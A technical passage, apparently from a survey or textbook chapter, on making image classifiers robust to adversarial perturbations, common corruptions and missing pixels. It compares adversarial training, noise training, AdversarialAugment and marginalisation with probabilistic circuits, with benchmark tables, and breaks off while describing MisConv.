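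One-step training can cause a similar illusion, called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to FGSM but not to PGD. Training methods that use less computation can work at one perturbation bound and fail completely at a larger one. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack. A small network trained with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy of 47.0 percent at an l-infinity bound of 8/255 and 22.3 percent at 16/255. FreeAT, which needs less computation, reached 40.2 percent at 8/255 but zero at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, a one-step method called N-FGSM performed about as well as PGD up to 16/255, but its robust accuracy fell to zero at 32/255.

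### Robust accuracy and its cost

RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of these classifiers with ordinary ones. The last column of the table gives the average loss of clean accuracy relative to an ordinary classifier with the same or a similar network design.

| Test | Classifiers | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
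|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

In the ranking as Bunzel found it, the best classifier on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity test was a WideResNet-94-16, with a clean accuracy of 93.6 percent and a robust accuracy of 75.3 percent. Attacks that change no pixel value by more than eight levels make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it normally gets right. *Auto-ART* gives the state of the art on this test as 70.7 percent, which was already out of date. The WideResNet was published in 2024, and the CIFAR-10 part of the collection has nothing newer, so unlisted networks from 2025 or 2026 may do better.

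The l2 scores for CIFAR-10 are higher partly because their bound is tighter. An l-infinity bound of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on these images, more than three times the l2 bound.

The estimates of lost clean accuracy are rough, because the ordinary and robust classifiers came from different laboratories with different training recipes. For about half the classifiers, Bunzel also had to use the accuracy of a related network design. Among exact matches, the average loss was 7.9 points on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity test, 4.0 on the l2 test, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two robust classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

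### The disagreement over common corruptions

Rusak and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand attacks do much worse on ImageNet-C than ordinary ones. Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks and reported gains. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network and test | Training | All 15 types | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Ordinary | 39.2 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
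| | l-infinity, released network | 29.1 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-C | Ordinary | 45.0 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| | l-infinity, released network | 35.0 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | 74.6 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| | l2, bound 0.1 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| | l2, bound 1.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the bound. Rusak and colleagues used networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, without adjusting the bound for corruptions. Kireev and colleagues trained networks at a range of bounds and kept the one with the highest accuracy on corrupted images. With l-infinity training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images was 82.7 percent at a bound of 1/255, but only 73.8 percent at the usual 8/255, slightly lower than with ordinary training. They argue that a large bound lowers clean accuracy, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted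 images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested fits this explanation, since its clean accuracy was only 60.5 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for the ordinary network.

The gain also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-100, even the best bounds raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5 to 47.7 percent with l-infinity training and to 48.4 percent with l2 training. The l2 network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at severity 1, but 2.5 points more accurate at severity 5. Kireev and colleagues did not run the experiment on the full ImageNet because testing many bounds would have required too much computation. The evidence for a large gain therefore comes from the small images of CIFAR-10, and nobody has shown that tuning the bound would turn the losses on the full ImageNet into a worthwhile gain.

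Both groups found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast. In the tests by Kireev and colleagues, even the smallest l2 bound, 0.01, lowered accuracy on contrast from 76.4 to 72.3 percent and on fog from 88.5 to 86.7 percent. Accuracy on both fell further at every larger bound. Noise training has the same weakness and a similar pattern of gains. At the best l2 bound, adversarial training raised accuracy by about 29 points on the three noise types but by only 3.7 points on the other 12 corruptions.

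In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an l-infinity bound of 8/255 had an average error of 23.6 percent on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 29.4 percent for ordinary training. The ordinary network was weak, with a clean accuracy of only 91.2 percent, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for ResNet-18 at the same bound. Adversarial training showed its usual pattern across corruption types, halving the error on noise and reducing it on blur, but raising it on weather corruptions from 19.8 to 25.9 percent.

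### Why a tiny bound can help with large corruptions

An l2 bound of 0.1 is far smaller than a typical corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise changes an image by an l2 distance of 2.2 at severity 1 and 5.3 at severity 5. Kireev and colleagues suggest that training against the worst tiny change moves the classifier's decision boundary away from the image, so large random changes are also less likely to cross it.

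Training on Gaussian noise can fail to cover very small changes to an image. In an image with many pixels, noise of a fixed strength nearly always has about the same total length, which is 2.8 on CIFAR-10 for a standard deviation of 0.05. Training on it controls the loss at that distance from the clean image, but not at smaller distances. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of this strength to every training image, the network's loss was lowest on noise of almost exactly that strength and higher on both weaker and stronger noise. They call this σ-overfitting. Leaving half of each batch clean largely removed the effect on CIFAR-10 and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5 to 85.0 percent. It only partly removed the effect on ImageNet-100, where the loss still had a peak at a noise strength of about 0.2.

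The 85.0 percent is higher than the best result for l2 training (83.4 percent), but the test includes Gaussian noise, which noise training uses. Without the three noise types, the scores work out to 83.9 percent for noise training with half the images clean and 83.8 percent for l2 training. Training with tuned noise takes less compute and did just as well on the remaining corruptions, so the main advantage of adversarial training here is that it can reach this level without training on a corruption from the test.

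AdvProp, an older method, is worth considering when fog matters. It trains on both clean and adversarial images but gives each its own normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network. The trained classifier uses only the layers for clean images. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, AdvProp scored 88.2 percent on fog, almost the same as ordinary training. Its scores for the individual corruption types average slightly more than its published overall score, so one of these figures may be wrong. Even if the fog score accounted for the whole discrepancy, it would still be 83 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for l2 training.

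Kireev and colleagues also developed a training method that perturbs the network's internal values as well as the pixels. It is based on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing the internal values they produce in a trained network. Searching for the image with the highest loss within an LPIPS bound is slow. Their relaxed version computes the gradient at several layers, moves each layer's values one step in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the result, without requiring that any real image produce those values. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for an earlier LPIPS method.

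On its own, this method scored 84.1 percent on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8 percent on the ImageNet-100 corruptions, slightly better than l2 training. Combining it with other methods also improved accuracy on corrupted images. Adding it to AugMix with its consistency loss raised accuracy from 88.6 to 89.6 percent on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3 to 61.1 percent on the ImageNet-100 corruptions, but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 88.4 to 87.1 percent.

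### Adversarial Noise Training

PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image, and the changes to neighbouring pixels can depend on one another. Rusak and colleagues thought this might be why adversarial training did so little to improve robustness to common corruptions. Their Adversarial Noise Training (ANT) instead searches for the most harmful noise distribution and draws each pixel's noise from it independently.

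A small network called the generator turns Gaussian random numbers into noise. It processes each pixel separately, so it can change how often large and small values occur but can't draw a pattern across the image. A program then scales the noise to a fixed l2 length. The generator's parameters φ and the classifier's parameters θ have opposite objectives:

min over θ of max over φ of E[ ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], with δ drawn from the generator and ‖δ‖₂ = ε

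The training starts from an ordinary ResNet-50 and works like this:

1. Leave half of each batch clean. Add noise from the current generator to 30 percent of the images and noise from saved earlier generators to the other 20 percent.
2. Alternate between updating the generator to raise the loss and updating the classifier to lower it.
3. After every third of an epoch, train a new generator from scratch against the current classifier and replace the old one.
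4. Continue for about 80 epochs.

The saved generators keep the classifier from forgetting earlier kinds of noise. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1 to 48.9 percent. The fresh generators are included because an old one can keep producing noise the classifier has already learned to handle.

The learned noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the median l2 length needed to cause an error was 39 with Gaussian noise and 16 with learned noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised these medians to 75 and 32, while ANT raised them to 137 and 95.

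The benefit for other corruptions was small. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The 3×3 version allows noise in neighbouring pixels to be correlated, so it can form small spots.

| Training | Clean | All 15 types | Types other than noise | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 35 | 44 |
| ANT, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 36 | 44 |
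| ANT, 3×3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 39 | 44 |
| ANT, 3×3, and stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 | 48 | 55 |

Outside the noise types, the independent version of ANT beat plain Gaussian noise by 0.6 points, and the 3×3 version did no better than Gaussian noise. The 3×3 version helped with snow, which looks somewhat like its spots. Adding stylised images to ANT produced the best result in the table, but Gaussian noise and stylised images together also reached about 50.5 percent outside the noise types. For corruptions other than noise, the adversarial search therefore added almost nothing beyond this simpler combination. ANT makes most sense for a camera with strong sensor noise of an unknown distribution.

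ANT also offers little protection against PGD. At an l-infinity bound of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, the ANT network was 28.6 percent accurate, compared with 18.1 percent for an ordinary network and 58.5 percent for an adversarially trained one.

### AdversarialAugment

Where DeepAugment alters an image-to-image network at random, AdversarialAugment (AdA), the method of Calian and colleagues, searches for the alteration that most harms the classifier. Let c be a trained image-to-image network whose layers have parameters φ₁, …, φ_K, and let δᵢ be the change to layer i. The objective is:

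min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(f(c with parameters φ + δ, applied to x), y) ], with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ν × ‖φᵢ‖₂ for every layer

The bound ν limits the change to each layer relative to the size of its parameters. Calian and colleagues found that 0.015 gave varied images that people could still recognise. For each training image, the method goes through these steps:

1. Choose a random change to each layer's parameters within the bound.
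2. Pass the image through the altered network and then through the classifier, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Move δ by a signed step, and scale back any layer's change that exceeds its bound. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times for CIFAR-10 or three times for ImageNet.
4. Compare the result with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. If they differ too much, blend the original back in until the difference is acceptable.
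5. Update the classifier on the resulting image, with the original label.

Calian and colleagues tried four image-to-image networks. EDSR enlarges small images, CAE compresses images, U-Net fills in missing pixels, and VQ-VAE rebuilds an image from a limited set of codes. The table shows the effect of adding AdA to other training methods. The CIFAR-10-C figures are plain error rates and the ImageNet-C figures are mCE, both in percent, so lower is better.

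| Other training | CIFAR-10-C, without AdA | With AdA (EDSR) | ImageNet-C, without AdA | With AdA (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.5 | 82.4 | 75.0 |
| AugMix | 12.3 | 9.4 | 77.1 | 72.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.9 | 12.4 | 73.0 | 65.5 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 | 7.8 | 70.1 | 62.9 |

AdA alone is usually worse than AugMix or DeepAugment alone. Adding it to the combination of the two gains only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C. The gain on ImageNet-C is about seven points, but clean accuracy falls from 71.6 to 69.3 percent. The ImageNet scores are also poor for the time, because Calian and colleagues trained on images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels to save computation. For comparison, they cite an mCE of 53.6 percent for AugMix and DeepAugment in earlier work.

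Most of the gain over that combination on ImageNet-C comes from the digital corruptions, where the error fell from 59.1 to 44.3 percent. The error fell by only two to three points each on noise and blur, and stayed at about 45 percent on weather corruptions. Two of the four networks compress or enlarge images, so their output may resemble JPEG compression and pixelation. Engineers should check for this overlap before treating the digital types as unseen.

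AdA also makes small attacks less effective. On CIFAR-10, AdA with EDSR had a robust accuracy of 41.1 percent at an l-infinity bound of 2/255, compared with 0.5 percent for ordinary training and 78.2 percent for l-infinity adversarial training. At an l2 bound of 0.5, its robust accuracy was 9.3 percent.

The search takes a lot of computation because every step runs through both the image-to-image network and the classifier. It also needs a separate set of parameter changes for every image. To save memory, Calian and colleagues processed eight CIFAR-10 images or one ImageNet image at a time on each processor.

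### When AdversarialAugment is guaranteed to work

Calian and colleagues proved that an idealised version of AdA is consistent, meaning that its error on randomly corrupted images approaches zero as the number of training images grows. The proof covers classification into two classes and needs the following conditions:

- Some setting of the classifier's parameters gives the correct label for every image.
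- Future corruptions come from an unknown distribution α over the parameters of the image-to-image network.
- Engineers know another distribution, β, that covers α. Any set of corruptions that has a positive probability under α must also have one under β.
- No corruption drawn from β changes the correct label of any image.
- The search finds the true worst corruption in β for each training image, and the training finds the best classifier for those corruptions.

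A perfect classifier exists and the corruptions don't change the labels, so the lowest possible worst-case error is zero. Training approaches this minimum as the amount of data grows. A classifier that makes no errors on the worst corruption in β also makes none on a random corruption from β. Because β covers α, it makes none on the future corruptions either.

DeepAugment is also consistent under the same conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that searching for the worst case is better than random sampling. Searching should have an advantage when data is limited. If a harmful corruption is common in future images but very rare in β, random sampling will seldom produce it, whereas a perfect search would always find it.

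The coverage condition is the hardest to meet. Calian and colleagues tested it by adjusting the parameters of EDSR and CAE to turn clean CIFAR-10 images into their CIFAR-10-C versions. The average SSIM between the results and the real corrupted images was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE, but both networks did badly on brightness and snow. The test penalised large parameter changes only lightly and did not enforce the bound from training, so the networks may be able to produce a wider range of images in this test than the classifier sees during training.

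A weaker version of the theorem allows for some failures. If a share γ of images lie too close to the boundary between classes, and a share r of future corruptions either change a label or fall outside the covered set, the final error is at most γ + r. Nobody can measure r for corruptions that have not yet appeared, so the formula shows what the method depends on but can't be used to certify a classifier.

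### Choosing the bound and spotting over-training

For a defence against attacks, the bound should come from the threat model. If an attacker can change pixel values by up to eight levels, a classifier trained with a bound of one level would be exposed, even if that bound gives better scores on fog. For common corruptions, engineers should tune the bound, starting small. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues got the best results at an l-infinity bound of 1/255 and an l2 bound of 0.1. Their search on ImageNet-100 implies a best l2 bound of 0.05 or 0.1, although its images have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's.

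Validation corruptions are good enough for choosing the perturbation bound. Kireev and colleagues first tuned the bound on the 15 test corruptions, then tuned it again using only the four validation corruptions. They got the same bound in every case except l-infinity training on ImageNet-100, where both bounds gave the same test accuracy. A bound chosen this way may still not suit a new family of corruptions.

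No single l2 bound on the training perturbations is best for every corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, the best bound was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while classifiers did best on fog and contrast with no adversarial training.

Over-training on one perturbation shows up in the held-out scores as higher accuracy on noise, pixelation and JPEG compression and lower accuracy on fog and contrast. If accuracy on clean and brightened images also falls noticeably, the perturbation bound is probably too large. Reducing it helps, but even tiny bounds lower accuracy on fog somewhat, so a classifier for foggy roads also needs training that covers low-contrast images.

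Testing at several strengths reveals problems that a test at the training strength would miss. With Gaussian noise, the loss should rise steadily as the noise gets stronger. A dip at the training strength is a sign of σ-overfitting, and the remedy is to train on more clean images. With adversarial perturbations, engineers who train with FGSM should run PGD on a few hundred validation images after each epoch. If accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM stays high, they should go back to an earlier copy of the network and train with more attack steps or a smaller perturbation bound.

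Testing a network under a different kind of bound from the one used in training is also useful. Calian and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at an l-infinity bound of 8/255, which allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. An l2 attack limited to a length of 1.0 still reduced its accuracy to 16.6 percent, because such an attack can concentrate the change on a few pixels and alter them by far more than eight levels. The network trained with an l2 bound of 0.5 kept 30.7 percent accuracy under the same attack.

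## Classifying images with missing pixels

Some damage removes pixels instead of altering them. A row of a camera's sensor can fail, or a bad connection can lose part of an image file. The system can often identify which pixels are missing, which makes some methods possible that wouldn't work for noise or fog.

Engineers have four main ways to handle incomplete images:

- Fill in the gaps and give the completed image to an ordinary classifier.
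- Delete pixels from the training images at random, so that the classifier learns to work with gaps.
- Train on the most harmful deletion for each image, a form of the min-max training used against small perturbations.
- Marginalise, which means summing over all the values the missing pixels could have had. This requires a generative classifier, one that models how likely an image is under each class.

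An example with only two pixels, each 0 or 1, helps to compare them. Classes A and B are equally common, and their images have these probabilities:

| First pixel, second pixel | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The classifier sees that the first pixel is 1, and the second pixel is missing.

### Filling in the gaps

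The simplest method puts a zero in every gap. Here the completed image is 1, 0. The classifier mistakenly treats the placeholder zero as a real measurement and answers B, because 1, 0 is more likely under class B (0.3) than under class A (0.1). But 70 percent of class A images start with 1, compared with 40 percent of class B images. If the gap is unrelated to the missing value, A is the better answer and will be right 64 percent of the time.

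A better method fills each gap with the most probable value. In 64 percent of images that start with 1, the second pixel is also 1, so this method fills in a 1 and classifies the image as A.

However, even the most probable filling can lead to the wrong class. Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Tensorial Mixture Models* with another two-pixel example, in which the second pixel is always missing. Class 0 makes up two-thirds of the images, and its second pixel is 1 about half the time. Class 1 makes up the rest, and its second pixel is always 1. Overall, the second pixel is 1 in about two-thirds of images, so the method always fills in a 1. Among images whose second pixel really is 1, class 1 is slightly more common, so the classifier always answers class 1 and is right only 33 percent of the time. Always answering class 0 would be right 67 percent of the time, almost as often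 as the best classifier that sees both pixels. Filling in a 1 ignores the one-third chance that the pixel was 0, and accounting for that chance would have favoured class 0 because class 1 images never have a 0 there.

### Training with simulated deletions

Engineers can avoid guessing the missing values by training the classifier on images with gaps. Sharir and colleagues tested how well this works when the test images have different gaps from the training images. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They set each pixel to zero independently with a fixed probability. They also gave the network a second image marking the missing pixels, which worked much better than the zeros alone.

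Each row of the table is for a network trained at one deletion rate, and the columns give its accuracy in percent at each test rate.

| Deleted in training | 25% deleted in test | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.9 | 97.8 | 78.9 | 32.4 | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 99.1 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 68.1 | 37.9 | 12.9 |
| 75% | 98.9 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 56.4 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 97.6 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 89.0 | 71.0 | 21.3 |
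| 95% | 95.7 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 30.5 |

The network trained with 25 percent of pixels deleted scored only 32.4 percent when 90 percent were missing, compared with 89.0 percent for the network trained at that rate. Like the networks trained on a single type of noise, it had specialised in the damage it trained on. The reverse mismatch did much less harm. With 25 percent of pixels missing, the network trained at 90 percent scored only 1.3 points lower than the one trained at 25 percent.

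Varying the deletion rate during training removes most of this weakness. A network trained that way scored 98.7, 98.4 and 97.0 percent at test deletion rates of 25, 50 and 75 percent, within 0.2 points of the networks trained at those rates. At a rate of 95 percent it scored 70.6 percent, 3.4 points lower than the network trained at that rate.

A change in the shape of the gaps does more harm. A network trained on images with missing rectangles, whose parameters were also varied at random, scored 83.2 percent when 75 percent of the pixels were missing independently and 35.8 percent when 95 percent were. Sharir and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers can't generalise to all kinds of deletion. The experiment with rectangles supports this conclusion better than the table does, because an engineer can easily vary the rate of deletion but can't simulate every shape of gap.

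### Training for the worst deletion

Another approach is to assume that at most K pixels will be missing and prepare the classifier for the worst choice of those pixels. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) takes this approach to keep the classifier from depending too much on any single input.

The method is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with a weight w_d for each pixel value x_d. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the weighted sum be the classifier's answer. Each pixel contributes y × w_d × x_d towards the right answer, and setting the pixel to zero removes its contribution. The worst deletion removes the K largest positive contributions, which leaves:

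worst-case margin = y × (w·x) − (sum of the K largest positive values of y × w_d × x_d)

The classifier is right if the margin is positive. Training minimises the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is above 1.

Suppose two classifiers each have a margin of 4 on a four-pixel image. In the first, one pixel contributes the whole margin, and in the second, each pixel contributes 1. Deleting the pixel that contributes most reduces the first classifier's margin to 0 and the second's to 3. Training for the worst deletion therefore spreads the weight over many pixels. For a linear classifier, sorting the contributions is enough to find the worst deletion.

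In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) replaced this problem with an approximation that standard linear programming software can solve, and proved bounds on its error. They also adapted the Perceptron, an algorithm that updates a linear classifier one example at a time. In a later version, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao describe the threat as an adversary who controls which inputs are deleted or corrupted.

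### Averaging the loss over random deletions

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, consider this worst case much rarer in practice than random failure, so they minimise the average loss over random deletions instead. Despite its name, their method is not the marginalisation in the list above. It averages over artificial damage to training images whose pixels are all known. The finished product is an ordinary linear classifier, which does not sum over anything when it labels a new image.

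Their method gives the same result as training on infinitely many damaged copies of each image, without producing any copies. For the quadratic loss, (w·x̃ − y)², where x̃ is the damaged image, the derivation is short. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance:

E[(w·x̃ − y)²] = (w·E[x̃] − y)² + Var(w·x̃)

Suppose the damage sets each pixel to zero with probability q, independently of the others, and divides the surviving pixels by 1 − q. The mean of each damaged pixel is then its original value x_d. The mean of its square is (1 − q) × (x_d / (1 − q))², or x_d² / (1 − q). Subtracting x_d² leaves a variance of x_d² × q / (1 − q). Because the deletions are independent, the variances add up:

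E[(w·x̃ − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) × Σ_d w_d² x_d²

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises large weights, especially on pixels with large values. Averaging over all N training images and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights:

w = [Σ_n x_n x_nᵀ + q/(1 − q) × S]⁻¹ × Σ_n y_n x_n

Here S is the matrix Σ_n x_n x_nᵀ with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. For this case, van der Maaten and colleagues print a formula with q(1 − q) instead of q/(1 − q), which doesn't match the variance in their own list of corruptions. At q = 0.5, the printed formula makes the penalty a quarter of the correct size.

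This penalty also spreads the weight across pixels. For example, for an image with pixel values (1, 1), a label of 1 and q = 0.5, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have zero loss on the clean image, but their penalties are 1 and 0.5, respectively.

The quadratic loss needs only the mean and variance of the damage, so the computation grows linearly with the number of real images. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, has no exact formula of this kind. Van der Maaten and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it, whose gradient takes about ten times as long to compute as that of the ordinary loss.

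They compared their method with Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method on MNIST, setting randomly chosen pixels in the test images to zero. With half the pixels deleted, averaging improved on ordinary training by 40 percent for the quadratic loss, 47 percent for the exponential loss and 60 percent for the logistic loss. The averaged logistic loss beat the worst-case method at every deletion rate, while the averaged quadratic and exponential losses beat it only when many pixels were missing.

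Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that training for the average case is better than training for the worst case when pixels go missing at test time. This is good evidence when pixels fail at random, but the test did not include an adversary, which the worst-case method is designed for. They also tuned every method on validation images with the same deletion rate as the test images, so the result doesn't show how the methods compare when the rate is unknown.

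### Summing over the missing values

A generative classifier doesn't have to prepare for a particular deletion rate or shape of gap. For each class y, it adds up the probabilities of all the complete images that agree with the visible pixels:

P(visible pixels | y) = sum over all values of the missing pixels of P(visible pixels, missing pixels | y)

It then multiplies each total by how common the class is and chooses the class with the highest result. In the two-pixel example, the total is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for class A and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for class B, so it chooses A.

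Sharir and colleagues show that this rule is optimal when pixels are "missing at random" (MAR), which means that which pixels are missing may depend on the visible pixels but not on the values of the missing ones. A dead sensor row satisfies this condition because it fails regardless of the scene. So does a program that uses the left half of a picture to determine whether to send the right half. A sensor that discards overexposed pixels doesn't satisfy it, because it removes pixels based on their own values.

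The proof starts from the best rule for any deletion process, which is to choose the class that maximises:

P(y | visible pixels) × P(these pixels go missing | visible pixels, y)

The second factor is a sum over the possible missing values. Each term is the probability of those values, given the visible pixels and the class, times the probability that these pixels go missing when they have those values. Under MAR, the probability of going missing is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum. The remaining probabilities add up to 1. The second factor is therefore the same for every class and can't affect the choice, so the chosen class is the one that is most probable given the visible pixels.

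The classifier therefore needs no information about how the pixels went missing, whether one by one or in rectangles, or at what rate. No other rule given the same incomplete images makes fewer errors on average. The error rate may still be high, since a digit with 99 percent of its pixels missing may be impossible to read.

### Deletions that depend on the hidden values

Now suppose that the second pixel goes missing only when it is 0. The missing pixel must then be 0, so the image is 1, 0. B is the right answer with a probability of 75 percent, but marginalising still gives A.

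The general rule classifies this case correctly. Among class A images that start with 1, one in seven has a 0 as its second pixel, which is then deleted. For class B, the share is three in four. Multiplying by these shares reduces class A's 0.70 to 0.10 and class B's 0.40 to 0.30, so the rule chooses B. This correction requires knowledge of the deletion process.

An adversary chooses which pixels to delete based on what they show. For example, the adversary can disguise a class B image with pixels 1, 0 by hiding the second pixel. The classifier labels the complete image correctly but labels it A when that pixel is hidden. This trick works on 30 percent of class B images.

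The guarantee can fail even if the adversary chooses which pixels to delete by looking only at those that stay visible. The proof assumes that, given the image, the deletions don't depend on its label, but a person uploading a picture usually knows what it shows.

### Computing the sum in one pass

Adding up the possible images one at a time is feasible for two pixels but not for a real picture. If half the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit are missing and each can only be black or white, there are 2³⁹² completions, or about 10¹¹⁸.

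Probabilistic circuits, also known as sum-product networks, can marginalise over missing pixels without listing every combination of their possible values. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) defines a circuit as a network in which each internal node computes a weighted sum or a product of its inputs. Marginalisation is easy when all the inputs to each sum cover the same pixels and the inputs to each product have no pixels in common.

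A small circuit can represent class A in the example as a mixture of two patterns. In the first, with weight 0.55, both pixels are always 1. In the second, with weight 0.45, each pixel is 1 with probability 1/3, independently of the other. When both pixels are visible and equal to 1, the circuit computes:

0.55 × 1 × 1 + 0.45 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.60

When the second pixel is missing, its factor in each product becomes 1:

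0.55 × 1 × 1 + 0.45 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.70

This is the total that marginalising requires, because each product contains only one factor for the second pixel, and that factor's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. The same reasoning applies at every layer of a larger circuit, so marginalising any set of pixels takes one pass through the network, the same as classifying a complete image.

The tensorial mixture model of Sharir and colleagues is a circuit laid out like a convolutional network:

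1. Divide the image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels that don't overlap.
2. Compute how likely each patch is under each of M simple patch types, which are Gaussian distributions. The main MNIST model had 32 types.
3. Combine neighbouring patches through alternating layers of weighted sums and products, until there is one output for each class.

Each output is the probability of the image under that class. If x_i is patch i and d_i its type, the output equals:

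P(x₁, …, x_N | y) = sum over all d₁, …, d_N of P(d₁, …, d_N | y) × P(x₁ | d₁) × … × P(x_N | d_N)

A digit has 196 patches, so a full table of the probabilities P(d₁, …, d_N | y) would need 32¹⁹⁶ entries for each class. The layers of sums and products store such a table compactly. To marginalise a missing patch, the program enters a 1 for each of the patch's types in step 2. If only part of a patch is missing, the program leaves out the factors for the missing pixels.

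### How the mixture model performed

Sharir and colleagues trained the mixture model on complete images, with no information about how pixels would go missing in the test images. They used MNIST and NORB, a set of photographs of toys, and deleted either independently chosen pixels or random rectangles from the test images. The mixture model did better than every other method they tested.

Five of the other methods filled in the missing pixels, one of them with an early diffusion model, before running a convolutional network. These generally worked well only when few pixels were missing. A nearest-neighbour method, which compares the visible pixels with every training image, beat most of the others but is too slow for practical use. The researchers did not test every method on every dataset.

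They also ran a small speech test, in which a convolutional network and the mixture model both recognised 78 percent of sounds in complete recordings. With half the signal missing, the mixture model scored 63 percent. The convolutional network scored 34 percent when average values filled the gaps and 48 percent with specialised audio repair.

Another experiment compared the mixture model with the linear method of Dekel and Shamir. The task was to tell two digits apart after training on 300 images of each. The test deleted n randomly chosen nonzero pixels, so it removed only parts of the handwriting. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all pairs of digits.

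| Deleted pixels (n) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekel and Shamir | 97.9 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 94.1 | 89.2 | 80.9 | 70.2 |
| Mixture model | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 93.9 | 87.1 | 76.3 |

The mixture model did better throughout, leading by 6.1 points with 150 deleted pixels. The linear method also required n to be known in advance and a separate classifier for each value of n. Marginalising requires the positions of the deleted pixels, and if the mixture model received them, it had information that the linear classifier did not use.

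These deletions are not MAR, since only pixels with ink can go missing, so the guarantee doesn't apply and marginalising may be far from the best rule. An MNIST digit has roughly 150 non-zero pixels on average, so many of the digits in the last column were blank. But the deleted pixels in those images trace the shape of the digit, and a classifier that treated the gaps as ink could recognise it. The good score shows that marginalising can work when MAR is violated if the deletions are partly random, but it isn't evidence about an adversary who picks the most misleading pixels.

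The theorem assumes that the classifier knows the true probabilities, but Sharir and colleagues trained the model mainly to separate the classes. On MNIST, they gave a weight of only 0.01 to the part of the loss that rewards a good model of the images, and a much larger weight made classification worse. They also switched off random regions inside the network during training, which amounts to training with missing data. They report that this helped only when few pixels were missing, so it probably doesn't explain the model's lead at high deletion rates.

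### MisConv

A full generative classifier is a big change for an engineer who already has a good convolutional network. Przewięźlikowski, Śmieja and colleagues (2021), in *MisConv*, modify only the network's first layer. Their method has four steps:

1. A second network looks at the visible pixels and estimates a probability distribution for the missing ones, in the form of a mixture of Gaussians.
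2. For each filter in the first layer, the program computes the mean and variance of the output over all possible fillings.
3. From these, it computes the average output after the activation function, which replaces negative values with zero.
4. The rest of the network processes these averages as usual.

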